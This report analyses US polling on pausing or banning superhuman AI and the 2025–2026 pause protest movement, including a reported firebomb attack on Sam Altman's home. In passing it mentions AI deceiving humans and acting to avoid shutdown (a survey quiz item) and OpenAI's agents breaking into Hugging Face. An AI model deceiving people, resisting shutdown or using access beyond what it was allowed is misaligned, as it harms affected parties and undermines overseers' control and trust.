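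The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the results as "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders". It also cites polls by Quinnipiac, YouGov and Pew that point the same way, which helps counter the objection that an advocacy group paid for the answer it wanted.

Other sponsors have other reasons to ask. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a question that the polling firm paid for itself, and the page includes a ready-made citation. Gallup ran its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded to keep the United States ahead in technology. News organizations pay for polls so they can report the results. Several asked about AI in September and October 2026,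 when runaway agents were in the news and the midterms were weeks away.

A poll's sponsor can influence what the public hears without faking anything, because it chooses the question and then decides which answer goes in the headline.

### What the Institute's 64 percent contains

The Institute's best-known figure is that 64 percent of adults oppose developing superhuman AI under present conditions. In the survey behind it, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. They also read that many researchers think such systems could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn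 of extreme risks.

In the order the firm reports its questions, people next rated six benefits and six risks as reasons for or against development, then answered the policy questions. They found both lists persuasive. Sixty-seven percent said solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent said possible human extinction was a good reason not to. The briefing was reasonably balanced, but people answered the policy questions after spending several minutes thinking about extinction, which most voters have not done.

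The question behind the 64 percent concerned how, if at all, developers should go ahead. As the firm describes them, the answers included:

- never develop the technology;
- develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe;
- develop it through normal business processes;
- develop it as quickly as possible.

Bryson Gillette combined the first two answers into a group it calls "not bought in", which is the 64 percent. Since 30 percent said "never", about 34 percent chose the conditional answer, which matches the October statement. Another 16 percent were "bought in", meaning they chose normal business or full speed, and the firm classed a further 16 percent as ambiguous.

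Adding the two answers gives 64 percent, a reasonable estimate of support for a prohibition today, since someone who never wants superhuman AI presumably doesn't want it now either. The sum is a bad estimate of support for the statement's terms, because nearly half of these people would keep the ban however safe the technology became. The Institute's highlights describe the sum correctly, but further down its summary puts "(64%)" directly after the safety condition and mentions "never" afterwards. A journalist reading quickly could easily report that 64 percent chose the condition alone.

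Another question in the same survey also found 64 percent support, this time for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Respondents rated several approaches on a scale from strong support to strong opposition, and 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. The two figures add up to 137 percent, so at least 37 percent of adults supported both an immediate pause and slow development. Among people who work in AI, slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52 percent also supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. Respondents could support each approach without having to choose between them, and many were probably expressing a general wish for caution rather than choosing a policy.

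The Institute also writes that only 5 percent support the status quo of fast, unregulated development, but this counts only the people who chose "as quickly as possible". The answer about normal business processes arguably better describes how companies work now. Including the people who chose it raises the figure for superhuman AI to 16 percent, which is still a small minority.

Its claim that understanding AI makes people more careful is weaker. Among people who scored high on the firm's AI quiz, 72 percent were "not bought in" on superhuman AI, against 49 percent of low scorers. But the quiz marked it correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who had been reading about the dangers of AI would score well on those items. People who called themselves advanced or expert users, however, were more open to letting the companies decide.

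### Why people support a pause but not a stop

The Verasight and Gallup surveys came out in the same year as the Institute's. Verasight asked about a temporary pause. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping safety rules but moving more slowly and dropping some rules to move faster, as Vigers and Lall explain in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The polls by news organizations came a year later and are described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

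| Poll | Sample and dates | What people had to judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 adults, 30 July to 4 August 2025 | "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", lasting until regulation is stronger | 67% favor, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
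| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project | US adults, 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or reduce them to go as fast as possible | 80% keep rules, 9% go faster, 11% unsure |
| CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 adults, 16 to 18 September 2026 | What should happen to the pace of AI development | Most want it slower, very few want it stopped |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September 2026 | Whether slowing AI down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
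| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24 to 28 September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | US adults, October 2026 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

Two-thirds of Americans favored a pause in 2025, and in 2026 very few wanted to stop. The results differ mainly because the polls offered different answers, not because opinion reversed. In a group of 100 people, for example, 10 might want AI development to stop, 55 to slow down, 25 to continue as it is, and 10 to speed up. A pollster who offers all four answers will find that only a tenth want a stop. A pollster who asks only whether they favor or oppose a temporary pause may get a yes from all 65 who want AI to stop or slow down, because a pause is the closest option for those who want it slower.

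Answers also depend on what would end the pause. Verasight asked about a temporary pause that would last until regulation was stronger, while the Institute asked about one that would last until safety was proven. It is hard to oppose waiting until something is safe. "Stop" has no end date, so it attracts only people who would be content without further progress.

The two kinds of question also differ in subject. Verasight asked about systems that outperform humans at most tasks, and the Institute asked about advanced AI that it had just described at length. CBS asked about AI development in general, which includes cancer research and better translation. A person can consistently want a ban on superintelligence but only slower progress on other AI, so the CBS result is less damaging to the campaigners than its headline suggests. It is a bigger problem for the much broader limits that Scher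 and colleagues propose.

Verasight also told people that "some experts" had proposed the pause. Mentioning experts can raise support for an idea, especially among people who have never considered it. Only 36 percent favored the pause strongly, and another 31 percent somewhat.

None of these questions mentioned inspectors, tracked researchers or the possible use of force. The surveys do bear on the risk that Trump emphasizes, losing to China. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73 percent chose safety and 23 percent chose staying ahead. Gallup's respondents preferred rules to speed even though 79 percent of them thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most Americans evidently want the country to be careful and to stay ahead, but they have not had to say which they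 would give up if a careful United States actually fell behind.

Leaving out a middle answer can change a result just as much. Ipsos carried out two of the polls a few weeks apart. In the ABC and Washington Post poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. In the Reuters poll, 39 percent said AI was having a negative impact and only 11 percent a positive one, while the other half were unsure or didn't answer. An industry lobbyist and a campaigner could therefore give a senator very different figures for how many Americans think AI is good for society, and both would be accurate.

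In spring 2023, soon after the pause letter, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that about half of American adults supported a pause on some AI research and about a quarter opposed it. Support was higher in 2025 polls, but they asked different questions, so the increase may not be real. Quinnipiac University's polls are better evidence of a change in opinion because they repeated a question, though it was about AI's harms rather than a pause. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum 2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March 2026, up 11 points since April 2025.

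### Sampling error against wording

Pollsters publish a margin of error, and readers tend to treat it as the full uncertainty in a result. It covers only the luck of the draw, meaning that another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too fast. The margin of error for that result is 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 2,140), or 2.0 percentage points. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of 1,277 adults thought a slowdown would be good, and the same formula gives a margin of 2.7 points. The pollsters report larger margins, 2.9 and 3 points, mainly because weighting the samples to match the population makes the estimates less precise, and because a single published margin applies to all results, including those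 near 50 percent, where the error is greatest.

The combined margin of error for two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. With the published margins, that is √(2.9² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The two results are 9 points apart, more than twice what sampling would normally produce. The interviews were only about a week apart, so a change of opinion can't explain much of the gap either. "Too fast" describes the present, and a person can say it without being sure that a slowdown would be good.

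The Reuters/Ipsos poll contains an even larger gap, of 18 points. Among the same 1,277 people, 55 percent favored slowing down and 73 percent favored putting safety ahead of staying in the lead. Some of that gap reflects a real difference between the two ideas, not just the wording. To test wording alone, a pollster would ask two random halves of the same sample different versions of one question. Still, campaigners and reporters use all these figures to measure whether Americans want to slow AI down, and for that purpose the choice of question can shift the result by several times the margin of error.

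The Future of Life Institute's survey found 64 percent support for a pause, and Verasight's found 67 percent. The 3-point difference is within the combined margin of error of √(2.2² + 3.1²), or 3.8 points, so the results are statistically indistinguishable. Because the Institute campaigns against superintelligence and Verasight is in the business of selling surveys, their similar results on a similar question are decent evidence that the Institute's sponsorship did not distort its result.

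Sampling error may also explain some reported changes in opinion. The Straits Times reports that the share of Americans who see a negative impact from AI rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, the 3-point rise is smaller than the combined margin of error, and opinion may not have changed.

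### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans on almost every 2026 poll question. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In the ABC and Washington Post poll, 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans called AI bad for society. One-third of adults in that poll saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, including 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans.

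These gaps are substantial, but they are mostly in how alarmed people feel. The parties are much closer on what the government should aim for. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI and to protecting workers, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults support each. The parties disagreed over the environment, which Democrats emphasized, and competition with countries like China, which mattered more to Republicans.

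It is harder to tell whether the partisan gap has widened. In 2025, Gallup found that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favored keeping safety rules, a gap of only 9 points. Bryson Gillette described people "not bought in" on superhuman AI as ideologically similar to adults overall, although the small "bought in" group leaned Republican. The 22-point gap on AP-NORC's question about pace may be another effect of wording rather than a sign of rapid polarization, because Republicans can agree much more easily with a question about keeping rules that supposedly already exist than with one implying that the industry should slow down.

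AP-NORC and the University of Chicago repeated one question, about AI's effect on the environment. Newsmax's *AP-NORC Poll* (2025) reports that about half of Democrats and one-third of Republicans were extremely or very concerned. A year later, the shares were about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. Concern rose in both parties but more among Democrats, widening the gap from roughly 17 points to roughly 27, based on these rounded figures.

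This is the best available evidence that the parties are moving apart on AI, but it concerns a subject on which they were already far apart. It does not establish the same trend for loss of control. A majority of Republicans still disagree with their president on the pace of AI.

Neither party has yet gained much trust from public worry about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither party could do a good job. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

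### Does anyone vote on it?

The preference people state when asked about an issue is different from the issue's salience, which is how much it affects what they do, especially how they vote. Politicians know that the 64 percent who oppose superhuman AI could include millions who would never give up anything to stop it.

A month before the midterms, Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important 16 issues were to their vote. AI ranked eleventh in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government. It was "very important" to 44 percent of voters, compared with 84 percent for the economy. Voters again split by party, with AI very important to 54 percent of those who preferred Democratic candidates and 34 percent of those who preferred Republicans.

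In CNN's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote. But in a post-election webinar on 10 November, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the remark but gives neither the question nor the sample size, so Cygnal's figure deserves less confidence than a published survey.

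Both figures can be right. CNN lets voters rate each factor separately and call as many of them crucial as they like. In Cygnal's poll, as Buchanan describes it, voters have to choose which options to put at the top. Suppose 23 voters out of 100 call AI crucial, but 22 of those think that prices or corruption matter even more. The same opinions would put AI at 23 percent in CNN's format and at 1 percent in a ranking that counts only each voter's top issue.

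In Cygnal's usual ranking of top concerns, an issue can come first with less than a quarter of voters. Inflation and the economy led the list with 23 percent in its *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2025). AI and data centers received the same share in CNN's exit poll a year later, but that was a poor result because voters could rate several issues as crucial. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called government corruption crucial and nearly as many said the same of the cost of living.

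CNN's exit poll also had a question that allowed only one answer, but AI was not among the choices. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* lists the six options: the economy, the state of democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration. Estado de Minas' *Economia e democracia foram os temas mais importantes para americanos nas eleições* (2026) reports that, of more than 79,000 respondents, 39 percent chose the economy, 32 percent democracy and 14 percent immigration. The poll therefore does not show that AI was unimportant to voters.

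Even answers to the rating question were reported in different ways. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a "major factor" for over half of voters, compared with the 23 percent figure. CBS probably combined voters who called them important with those who called them crucial. Its exit poll overview, CBS News (2026), reports that corruption was a major factor for roughly nine in ten, which matches the 90 percent that Estado de Minas gives for "crucial or important".

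The two broadcasters were probably also describing the same interviews. SSRS (2025), which runs the Voter Poll, says the national networks and the Associated Press shared it in the 2025 elections, and Estado de Minas describes a similar consortium in 2026. Agreement between CNN, CBS and AP therefore doesn't independently confirm these figures.

A ranking like Cygnal's is more useful to a candidate choosing topics for her television advertisements, and it suggests talking about prices. A legislator voting on an AI bill should pay more attention to ratings, because voters can punish a politician over their fourth most important issue if she is on the wrong side of it and her opponent is not. Pew found this kind of risk with data centers. Sixty-one percent of voters said they dislike political leaders who support building them nearby, and 8 percent said they like such leaders. When asked which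 industries Democrats should crack down on, Buchanan's own respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. In August, Cygnal's *Poll* (2026) had listed data centers among the forces shaping the midterm electorate.

Most of the measurable voter concern about AI is about data centers, which makes it a poor proxy for concern about superintelligence. CBS and Scripps News both describe the exit poll item as being about AI data centers, so a voter could call it crucial because of her electricity bill. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed a data center in their community. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 10 percent utility costs, and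 13 percent a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Someone who fears loss of control would probably be in that last group, along with people who simply dislike chatbots.

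## Who campaigns for a pause, how, and with how many people?

Protests are a better test than polls of how much people care, because marching takes an afternoon, blocking a door can lead to arrest, and a hunger strike can damage someone's health. Judging by its protests, the campaign for a pause has a small but very committed following. Its largest marches have drawn a few hundred people each, while the October 2025 statement has more than 70,000 signatures.

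### Whom each group wants to move

PauseAI has campaigned since 2023 for a halt to the development of frontier AI. It is now a confederation of groups in 17 countries, according to *Pull the plug*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of an October 2026 Guardian report. It keeps to petitions, public education and lawful marches. The British branch mainly urges its own government to stop companies from developing the next generation of AI. Its director, Joseph Miller, recalls in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only he and the organizer, Alistair Stewart, came to the branch's first protest. The US branch, a separate nonprofit founded by Holly Elmore, also trains volunteers to lobby members of Congress.

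Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, targets the heads of AI companies. Its only demand is that the chief executive of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing if all the other major labs in the world do the same (Financial Express, 2026). An executive can agree to this without falling behind competitors. In January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about a collective pause, he answered "I think so".

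The condition also weakens the promise. If every company promises to stop once the others have stopped, they can all keep their word while they keep training. A pause would require a common starting date as well as verification, and "in the world" means that Chinese labs would have to join. The group seems to accept this. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* describes its wider proposal as an international agreement, including China, to stop training larger and more capable models. Under this proposal, people could keep using existing systems, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety.

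Stop AI uses civil disobedience. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) traces the group to two men who met through PauseAI and wanted to use direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, had already fasted for two weeks over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the end of Roe v. Wade. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stop AI members sat down in front of the company's entrance in San Francisco. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and issued citations. Reichstadter called the action a first step toward mass collective action, so it was aimed at the public as much as at Anthropic.

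ControlAI, a nonprofit that started in London, lobbies legislators directly. Its staff email legislators, most of whom have never worked on AI, and ask for a meeting. At the meeting they explain the risk of extinction and answer questions. Then they ask the legislator to support a short statement that superintelligent AI threatens national and global security and that the most powerful systems need binding rules. ControlAI publishes the names of those who agree, so anyone can check them. It also has an online form that helps constituents write to their representatives.

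Leticia García Martínez, who led many of ControlAI's briefings, wrote in May 2025 that the group had briefed more than 70 members of the UK's national and devolved parliaments. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians supported ControlAI's statement. A legislator's signature matters more than a celebrity's because the legislator may have to defend it to their party and can vote on a bill. However, members of the House of Lords cannot vote on the rules for what a company in California may train.

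Irreplaceable is the newest of these groups and has the broadest demands. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded it, and it launched in August 2026 to press for federal legislation, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Its three aims are "a say" in how people use AI, "a stake" in the economy, and "a slowdown" to prevent systems that pose existential risks. According to Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, the group wants to agree on a shared agenda in 2027, question every candidate in 2028, push a new president and Congress to act in early 2029, and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030.

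This plan is a sensible way to pass a law, but an odd choice for someone who expects superintelligence soon, because the rules would come too late. A man marching in London in November 2026 told the news agency Anadolu, in an interview that Yeni Şafak carried, that superintelligence could arrive within one or two years.

### The turnouts

Organizers, reporters and sympathetic outlets have counted these crowds, and their figures sometimes differ. For the San Francisco march of 11 July 2026, Financial Express gives about 400 people without saying who counted them, while Hindustan Times gives "over 200" and credits the San Francisco Chronicle. The lower figure is easier to trust because it comes from a named local newspaper. Trazzi counted "nearly 200" at his March event, so attendance may have doubled in four months or hardly changed, depending on which July figure is right.

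Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at the February 2026 London march at about 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug, which organized the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day, including people who came to the discussion afterwards. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) gives "more than 300" for February and only "hundreds" for November.

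Reporters covering the October walkout gave the number of locations more often than the number of participants. *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (News 12, 2026) reports dozens of students at one campus, and KQED reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI. The New York Post estimated the size of a smaller San Francisco march in September. Leslie Eastman quotes that estimate in an article that Welborn (2026) reposts in part in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*.

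| Date | Event | People | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First PauseAI UK protest, London | 2 | Miller, in Foot |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI protest, London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes at Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London | Reichstadter and Trazzi | Morgan |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug march, London | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Transformer for the peak, Pull the Plug for the day |
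| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race march, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, in Financial Express |
| 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race march, San Francisco | Over 200, or about 400 | San Francisco Chronicle, in Hindustan Times; Financial Express |
| 17 September 2026 | March to OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall, San Francisco | A few dozen | New York Post, in Welborn |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable's walkout in about 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI, dozens at SUNY Purchase | KQED; News 12 |
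| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK march, London | Hundreds | Anews |

If the average walkout site drew between 24 and 100 people, the national total was between 1,200 and 5,000. This is a rough guess, because a few large campuses could raise it considerably. Even the higher figure is far below the turnout at the 1982 nuclear freeze rally in New York, which Irreplaceable cited and which drew about a million people.

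Online interest grew much faster than turnout at protests. PauseAI used to sign up roughly 50 volunteers a week. That rose to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, then to 681 in one week of September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days. Yet the San Francisco march on 17 September, just over a week after Coxon's warning, drew only a few dozen people, though it passed near a technology conference with more than 40,000 attendees.

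Some of this gap is normal, since a new volunteer may live far from any march and needs time to become active. PauseAI also had to split its efforts among protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the same week. The Berlin rally was one of the first of its kind in Germany. One activist's story in Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) suggests another reason so few people come. Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign, had thought about superintelligence for a decade. He had assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if anyone did, other people would deal with it. Many of those who favor a pause in polls probably also assume that other people will deal with the problem.

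### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike can attract attention without a crowd. Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic from 1 September 2025 and took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Trazzi began his strike in London a few days after Reichstadter started. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the protests, but Anthropic and DeepMind did not respond. The strike first made Trazzi known, and half a year later he was able to bring nearly 200 people onto the street.

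Elliot Callender, who is 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026. He wants the company to stop recursive self-improvement and all other AI training and development. According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), he also wants Anthropic to spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Anthropic was unlikely to agree to this spending because it had sold shares to the public a few days earlier. Callender also asked Californians to call their governor and request a legislative session on recursive self-improvement, a far more achievable request.

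Callender explained in Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go without food for more than 40 days. The method therefore depends on the company caring about its reputation or about him, and the protester bears all the hardship. He was on the tenth day of his strike on 2 December.

Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, notes that AI safety advocates describe the danger as urgent, yet few of them are open to drastic measures. A person who fears extinction but thinks a blockade would put off voters has a good reason to protest without blocking anything, so this reluctance doesn't show that advocates disbelieve their own warnings. Research on older movements could help show whether blockades do put off voters.

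### What people walked out about

Irreplaceable held its National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms. It had recruited student leaders for walkouts at more than 100 colleges but reached only about 50 places. The walkouts still covered far more of the country than any earlier protest for a pause. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists planned sites in Arkansas, Oklahoma and Louisiana, far from AI companies' head offices.

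WTXL reports that organizers wanted the freeze on new AI development to last until the public had more say in how AI is used, a share in its economic benefits, and stronger safety protections. Unlike the October 2025 statement, these terms don't mention scientific consensus. A government could meet the first two conditions with public hearings and a tax on AI profits. Whether the freeze addressed loss of control would then depend on how "stronger safety protections" was defined.

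At each site, people emphasized the problems they knew:

- At Florida A&M University, students working with the group Dream Defenders talked about AI surveillance. One also raised job applications that software had rejected before any recruiter saw them.
- At the Colorado School of Mines, the organizer talked about cheating in class, climate change, and computing students who had studied for four years only to enter a job market that might not want them.
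- In downtown Denver, the rally met outside the Public Utilities Commission. Its organizer asked for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centers, as Denver7 reports.
- In Boston, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association summed up his union's demands as "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News (2026).
- Outside OpenAI in San Francisco, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

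Foreign coverage also moved the emphasis away from superintelligence. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, which relays a France 24 report, attributes the protests mainly to fear of losing jobs and does not mention that some people marched about extinction.

Irreplaceable planned it this way. Its strategy for 2026 is to start from existing anger over data centers, electric bills, layoffs and harm to children. Catastrophic risk comes back later, as part of the law it wants in 2029. On the recruiting page for the walkout, however, five of the seven quotations came from current or former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, including both chief executives, and warned about extinction, loss of control or the speed of development. The organizers clearly wanted superintelligence on the agenda, but many local speakers had other worries.

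### Does a wider movement help the case against superintelligence?

Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, argued for a broader coalition when he spoke to the London crowd in February. He said that people concerned about safety, labor, art and democracy had all concluded that AI should slow down. Transformer's reporter met illustrators who accused AI of stealing their work, people worried about the water that data centers use, and one man who feared that a superintelligence would turn him into a paperclip. Few of them would have come to a march about the others' concerns. The event drew several times as many people as PauseAI's protest the summer before.

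Later turnouts make it doubtful that the coalition caused that growth. PauseAI UK's November march was specifically about AI development and still drew hundreds. In San Francisco, the walkout, with its broad demands, drew about two dozen people to OpenAI, while Stop the AI Race's July march, with its single demand, had drawn at least 200. The comparison is imperfect because the march was on a Saturday and the walkout was on a Tuesday. Still, the evidence so far is that widening the demands brought in more places and organizations but did not draw bigger crowds in the cities that already had a pause movement.

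Irreplaceable's partner organizations may matter more in the long run, because a senator will find a nurses' union harder to ignore than 24 people outside an office. The partners include National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement. These groups have members, staff and years of experience dealing with Congress, and PauseAI has little of that.

Politicians might give the coalition what most of its members want and stop there. A legislator can already point to the December permitting law when constituents complain that data centers raise their electric bills, but that law does not prevent anyone from training a superintelligence. Nurses and teachers could also get good rules for hospitals and schools and reasonably decide that they have won. The pause groups would then have helped build a coalition that stops campaigning before it reaches their part of the agenda.

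A second drawback is that Irreplaceable's partners may put off Republicans who worry about superintelligence. The partners include the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE, whereas the October 2025 statement had both Bannon and Rice behind it. Humans First, another campaign group, dropped its cross-party approach in 2026 to focus on conservative activists, and its progressive staff left to form their own organization, according to The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the group. Two campaigns with separate audiences might reach more people than one, but they could also lead voters to think that concern about AI comes in a left-wing and a right-wing version.

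The original demand survives for now because the pause groups still hold their own protests. In November, marchers in London asked for a moratorium on training larger systems until people could do it safely, a demand very close to the October statement. Africanews' *US* (2026) reports that the crowd outside Anthropic that month chanted "What's our goal? Human control" and carried signs against recursive self-improvement. The coalition will face a difficult decision about what it can give up when Congress starts to bargain over a bill.

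A campaign about AI can easily leave out superintelligence, as one in Britain has. PauseAI's partner from February, Pull the Plug, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the call for a London march on 5 December 2026, covers misinformation, surveillance, copyright, data centers and harm to marginalized groups, but doesn't mention superintelligence.

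### Who pays for the protests?

Critics call the pause movement astroturf, meaning that wealthy backers have paid for a campaign that only looks grassroots. Much of this criticism targets effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk.

Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organizers $2,000 a week, equivalent to $104,000 a year. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship said Irreplaceable originated there. Irreplaceable has an Education Fund and an Action Fund but does not name its donors. The Dossier similarly criticizes Humans First, saying that its founders worked at the Center for AI Safety and that the Center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient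 Giving, which distributes Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's money. In Britain, Pull the Plug's organizers say an anonymous person in the AI industry funds them.

Other charges are weak. Eastman, writing for the conservative site Legal Insurrection, suspects a manufactured protest because the marchers had custom T-shirts and a consistent message, but any amateur group can manage both. Protos mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster who supported effective altruism, but shows no link between him and Irreplaceable.

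Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone paid people to march, though paid organizers are common in political campaigns. The small turnouts also make paid marchers less likely, since a rich backer would presumably have hired more than two dozen people. National Nurses United and the Massachusetts teachers' union also existed long before this campaign and have their own reasons to worry about AI.

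The complaint about secrecy is fair, though. Irreplaceable calls itself a "people-powered movement" and tells supporters that the other side has the money, but it doesn't say who pays its own organizers. A group that asks the public to take control of AI away from a few rich people should disclose whether any rich people fund it, and who they are. Publishing its donors would do it little harm and would deprive its critics of their best argument.

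### Threats and violence

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in its San Francisco offices to stay inside because of a reported threat from a man who had been part of Stop AI. According to an internal message reported by Wired, he had expressed interest in physically harming staff. Stop AI distanced itself from him and restated its commitment to nonviolence.

The most serious case came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at about four in the morning and set an outside gate on fire. The authorities say that less than an hour later the same man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors charged him with crimes including two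 counts of attempted murder. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he was carrying a document about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack, posted 34 messages and took no other part in the group. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI banned him only after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which is routine after a ban, but stopped on realizing that investigators might need them.

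PauseAI condemned the attack and wished Altman and his family safety. The Future of Life Institute also condemned it, according to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home* quotes a similar statement from Stop AI. Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

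As of June, police were looking for a possible accomplice but had not found one. They wanted to identify a young woman who had called the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. New details about his mental health came out at the same time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). It is therefore too early to say how much his fear of AI motivated the attack.

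None of the groups organized or excused the attack. It is harder to say whether a movement that tells people they may all die soon will inevitably push a few of them toward violence. PauseAI argues the opposite, that frightened people are more likely to act alone and without support if they have no peaceful outlets. That is plausible, but this case doesn't support it very well because, if the charges are true, Moreno-Gama had found a peaceful group, received a warning from it, and attacked anyway.

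## How could public pressure change policy, and what does research on other movements show?

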